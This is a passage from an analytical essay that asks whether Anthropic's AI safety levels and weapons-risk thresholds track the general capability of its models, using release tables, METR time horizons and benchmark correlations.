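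But release dates predict which model is more capable almost as well as the levels do. In 14 of the pairs, the ASL-3 model is also the newer one, so choosing the newer model gives the same answer. In the other four, the release date doesn't help or points to the wrong model: Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, and Haiku 4.5 with each of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The more capable model has the higher level in at least three of these four pairs, and probably in all of them.

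However, a reader could get the same answers from the models' names. At the time, Haiku was Anthropic's smallest class of model, Sonnet came next and Opus was the largest. Someone who knew this and the release dates would have learned very little about general ability from the safety levels.

### How much ability ASL-3 has covered

The weak claim applies only when two models have different levels, which has hardly happened since Haiku 4.5. The table lists Anthropic's releases from May 2025 on, with METR's time horizon for four of them. CB-1 is the current policy's lower weapons threshold, which calls for ASL-3 protections.

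| Release | Model | Safeguards | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | ASL-3, as a precaution | 101 minutes |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3, as a precaution | |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | 320 minutes |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | About 12 hours |
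| February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | At least as strong as ASL-3; selected partners only | At least 16 hours |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | At least as strong as ASL-3 | |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | For CB-1 | |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | For CB-1; extra filters on Fable | |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | For CB-1 | |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | ASL-3, for CB-1 | |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | ASL-3, for CB-1; extra filters on Fable | |
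| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | ASL-3, for CB-1; extra biology filters | |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | For CB-1, same as Opus 5 | |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | For CB-1, same as Opus 5 | |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | On Fable, reportedly as robust as for Fable 5.1 | |

The last row comes from two sources. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the two models to 9 November, and Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* does not mention a safety level.

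METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it using a large set of tasks, after finding out how long each one takes skilled people. A horizon of 101 minutes therefore describes work that would take a person 101 minutes, though the model may finish it much faster.

The horizon grew about sevenfold in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released both under the ASL-3 Standard. Mythos Preview's horizon was more than nine times that of Opus 4, and its safeguards against weapons misuse were still of the ASL-3 kind. These comparisons are rough. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The table also mixes figures from before and after a March 2026 correction that lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%, though a correction of that size can't explain a sevenfold rise.

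Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, shows the same trend across the industry. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about as large a gain as from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Anthropic's safety levels, by contrast, changed in May 2025 and then hardly at all.

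Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a large gain in capability without a change in safety level. Anthropic describes it as a bigger jump in capabilities than its previous few releases. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On CyberGym, a set of more than 1,500 tasks in reproducing known security flaws, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic let only a small number of partners use it, for cyber defence. This restriction was one of the company's strongest precautions to date, and Anthropic stressed that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it.

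Safeguards can also differ between copies of the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved organisations. They are equally intelligent and have the same ASL, yet Mythos may answer a question that Fable doesn't.

### Why there has been no ASL-4 model

Anthropic has never announced that a model needed ASL-4 safeguards. Through February 2026, it checked this for each of its leading models, and the need became steadily harder to rule out. Opus 4 was well below the thresholds that Anthropic associated with ASL-4. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 did so well on the early-warning tests that staff carried out a full assessment before concluding that it had not crossed a threshold. They warned that a clear answer in biology might soon be difficult or impossible to get.

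Opus 4.6 got the maximum score on most of the tests for automated research, so they could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers instead, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months. They said it had enough raw ability for much of the work but struggled to manage long tasks, adjust to new information and keep track of large codebases.

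Later that month, version 3 of the policy ended this series of checks. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new rules. Staff now ask whether a model has crossed one of the policy's named thresholds, and then describe the safeguards they have applied. They have treated one model after another as over CB-1, but have judged that no model they have reported on is over the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research.

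The absence of an ASL-4 model since February 2026 is poor evidence of slow progress, because Anthropic no longer assigns that level to new models. Its new thresholds are also worded differently, so nobody can say for certain where Opus 5.5 would have stood under the old ones.

### Whether dangerous skills follow general ones

The best argument for the weak claim is that a model's abilities tend to come together. Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test usually do fairly well on others, and they explain much of this with a common factor. A simple version for AI models is

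score of model i on test j = aⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ,

where gᵢ is the model's general ability, aⱼ reflects how easy the test is, λⱼ is how much the test depends on general ability, and uᵢⱼ is everything else, such as special training or luck. If λ is large for tests of dangerous skills and u is small, a model that crosses a danger threshold will usually have high general ability too.

Anthropic has published a small example of this pattern. It gave four models two tests of protein design, a skill with many good uses and some bad ones. In the first, a model designs new proteins to fit a description. In the second, it predicts which designs are worth testing in a lab.

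| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing proteins | 46.0% | 40.4% | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Choosing designs to test | 49.3% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

The correlation between the two rows is above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. It depends heavily on Sonnet 5, which did much worse than the others on both tests. Without Sonnet 5, only three models remain and the correlation falls to about 0.88. Both tests are about proteins, so they can't show that models better at biology are also better at, say, law. But the models' order on these tests roughly matches Anthropic's view of their overall ability, with Mythos 5.1 ahead and Sonnet 5 last.

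The tests of May 2025 are closer to actual danger, and their results followed general ability less consistently. The three models ranked in the expected order on the long tasks, which involve planning and many steps, but not on the two sets of questions. Sonnet 4 did worse than the older 3.7 Sonnet on virology questions with images, and both new models beat experts on slightly fewer weapons questions than 3.7 Sonnet had. Anthropic considers the second result unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Still, general ability may matter less for dangerous knowledge than for carrying out a long dangerous project.

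Anthropic wrote that the cybersecurity improvements in both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were what one would expect from better coding and reasoning, rather than a leap in hacking specifically. A common factor behind general ability and hacking skill would produce this pattern.

There are exceptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) says that the model performs almost as well as Opus 4.8 but is much worse at cybersecurity tasks. Haiku 5.5, the small model of October 2026, beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it had trouble using those predictions to design anything.

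Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 have similar general capability but different safeguards. They scored 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's own index of general capability, which puts them less than a month apart if Mowshowitz's conversion of 1.5 points to a month of progress holds here. Yet Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons, because it struggled with long, open-ended research. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5, but not Sonnet 5.5, filters that also restrict legitimate but risky biology research. Both count as CB-1 models, so the label doesn't distinguish between them.

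### Levels that Anthropic inferred from general ability

Anthropic now relies on the link between danger and general ability when it chooses safeguards. It says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold, but it treats Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as passing because they are broadly more capable than earlier models it had treated that way as a precaution. It gave Sonnet 4.6 a shorter assessment than Opus 4.6 because Sonnet 4.6 didn't advance the frontier, and kept it at ASL-3 after finding that it performed at or below Opus 4.6's level.

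This is a reasonable safety practice, since running a full human trial for every model would be slow and expensive, but it makes the levels less useful as evidence. Suppose a doctor assumes that tall people are heavy and so prescribes a strong dose to every tall patient. A stranger who sees the prescription can correctly guess that the patient is tall, but the match between dose and height isn't evidence that tall patients are heavy. Similarly, part of the match between Anthropic's levels and its models' ability comes from how staff assign the levels, and that part can't confirm that danger and ability go together.

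The practice could also hide exceptions. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic tested its weapons knowledge only with automated tests, without the human experts and volunteers it uses for some leading models. Haiku 5.5 has the CB-1 safeguards anyway, so the lighter testing made little difference this time. But if staff look less closely at weaker models, they are less likely to find one that is unusually dangerous for its general ability, and the record will make the weak claim look more accurate than it is.
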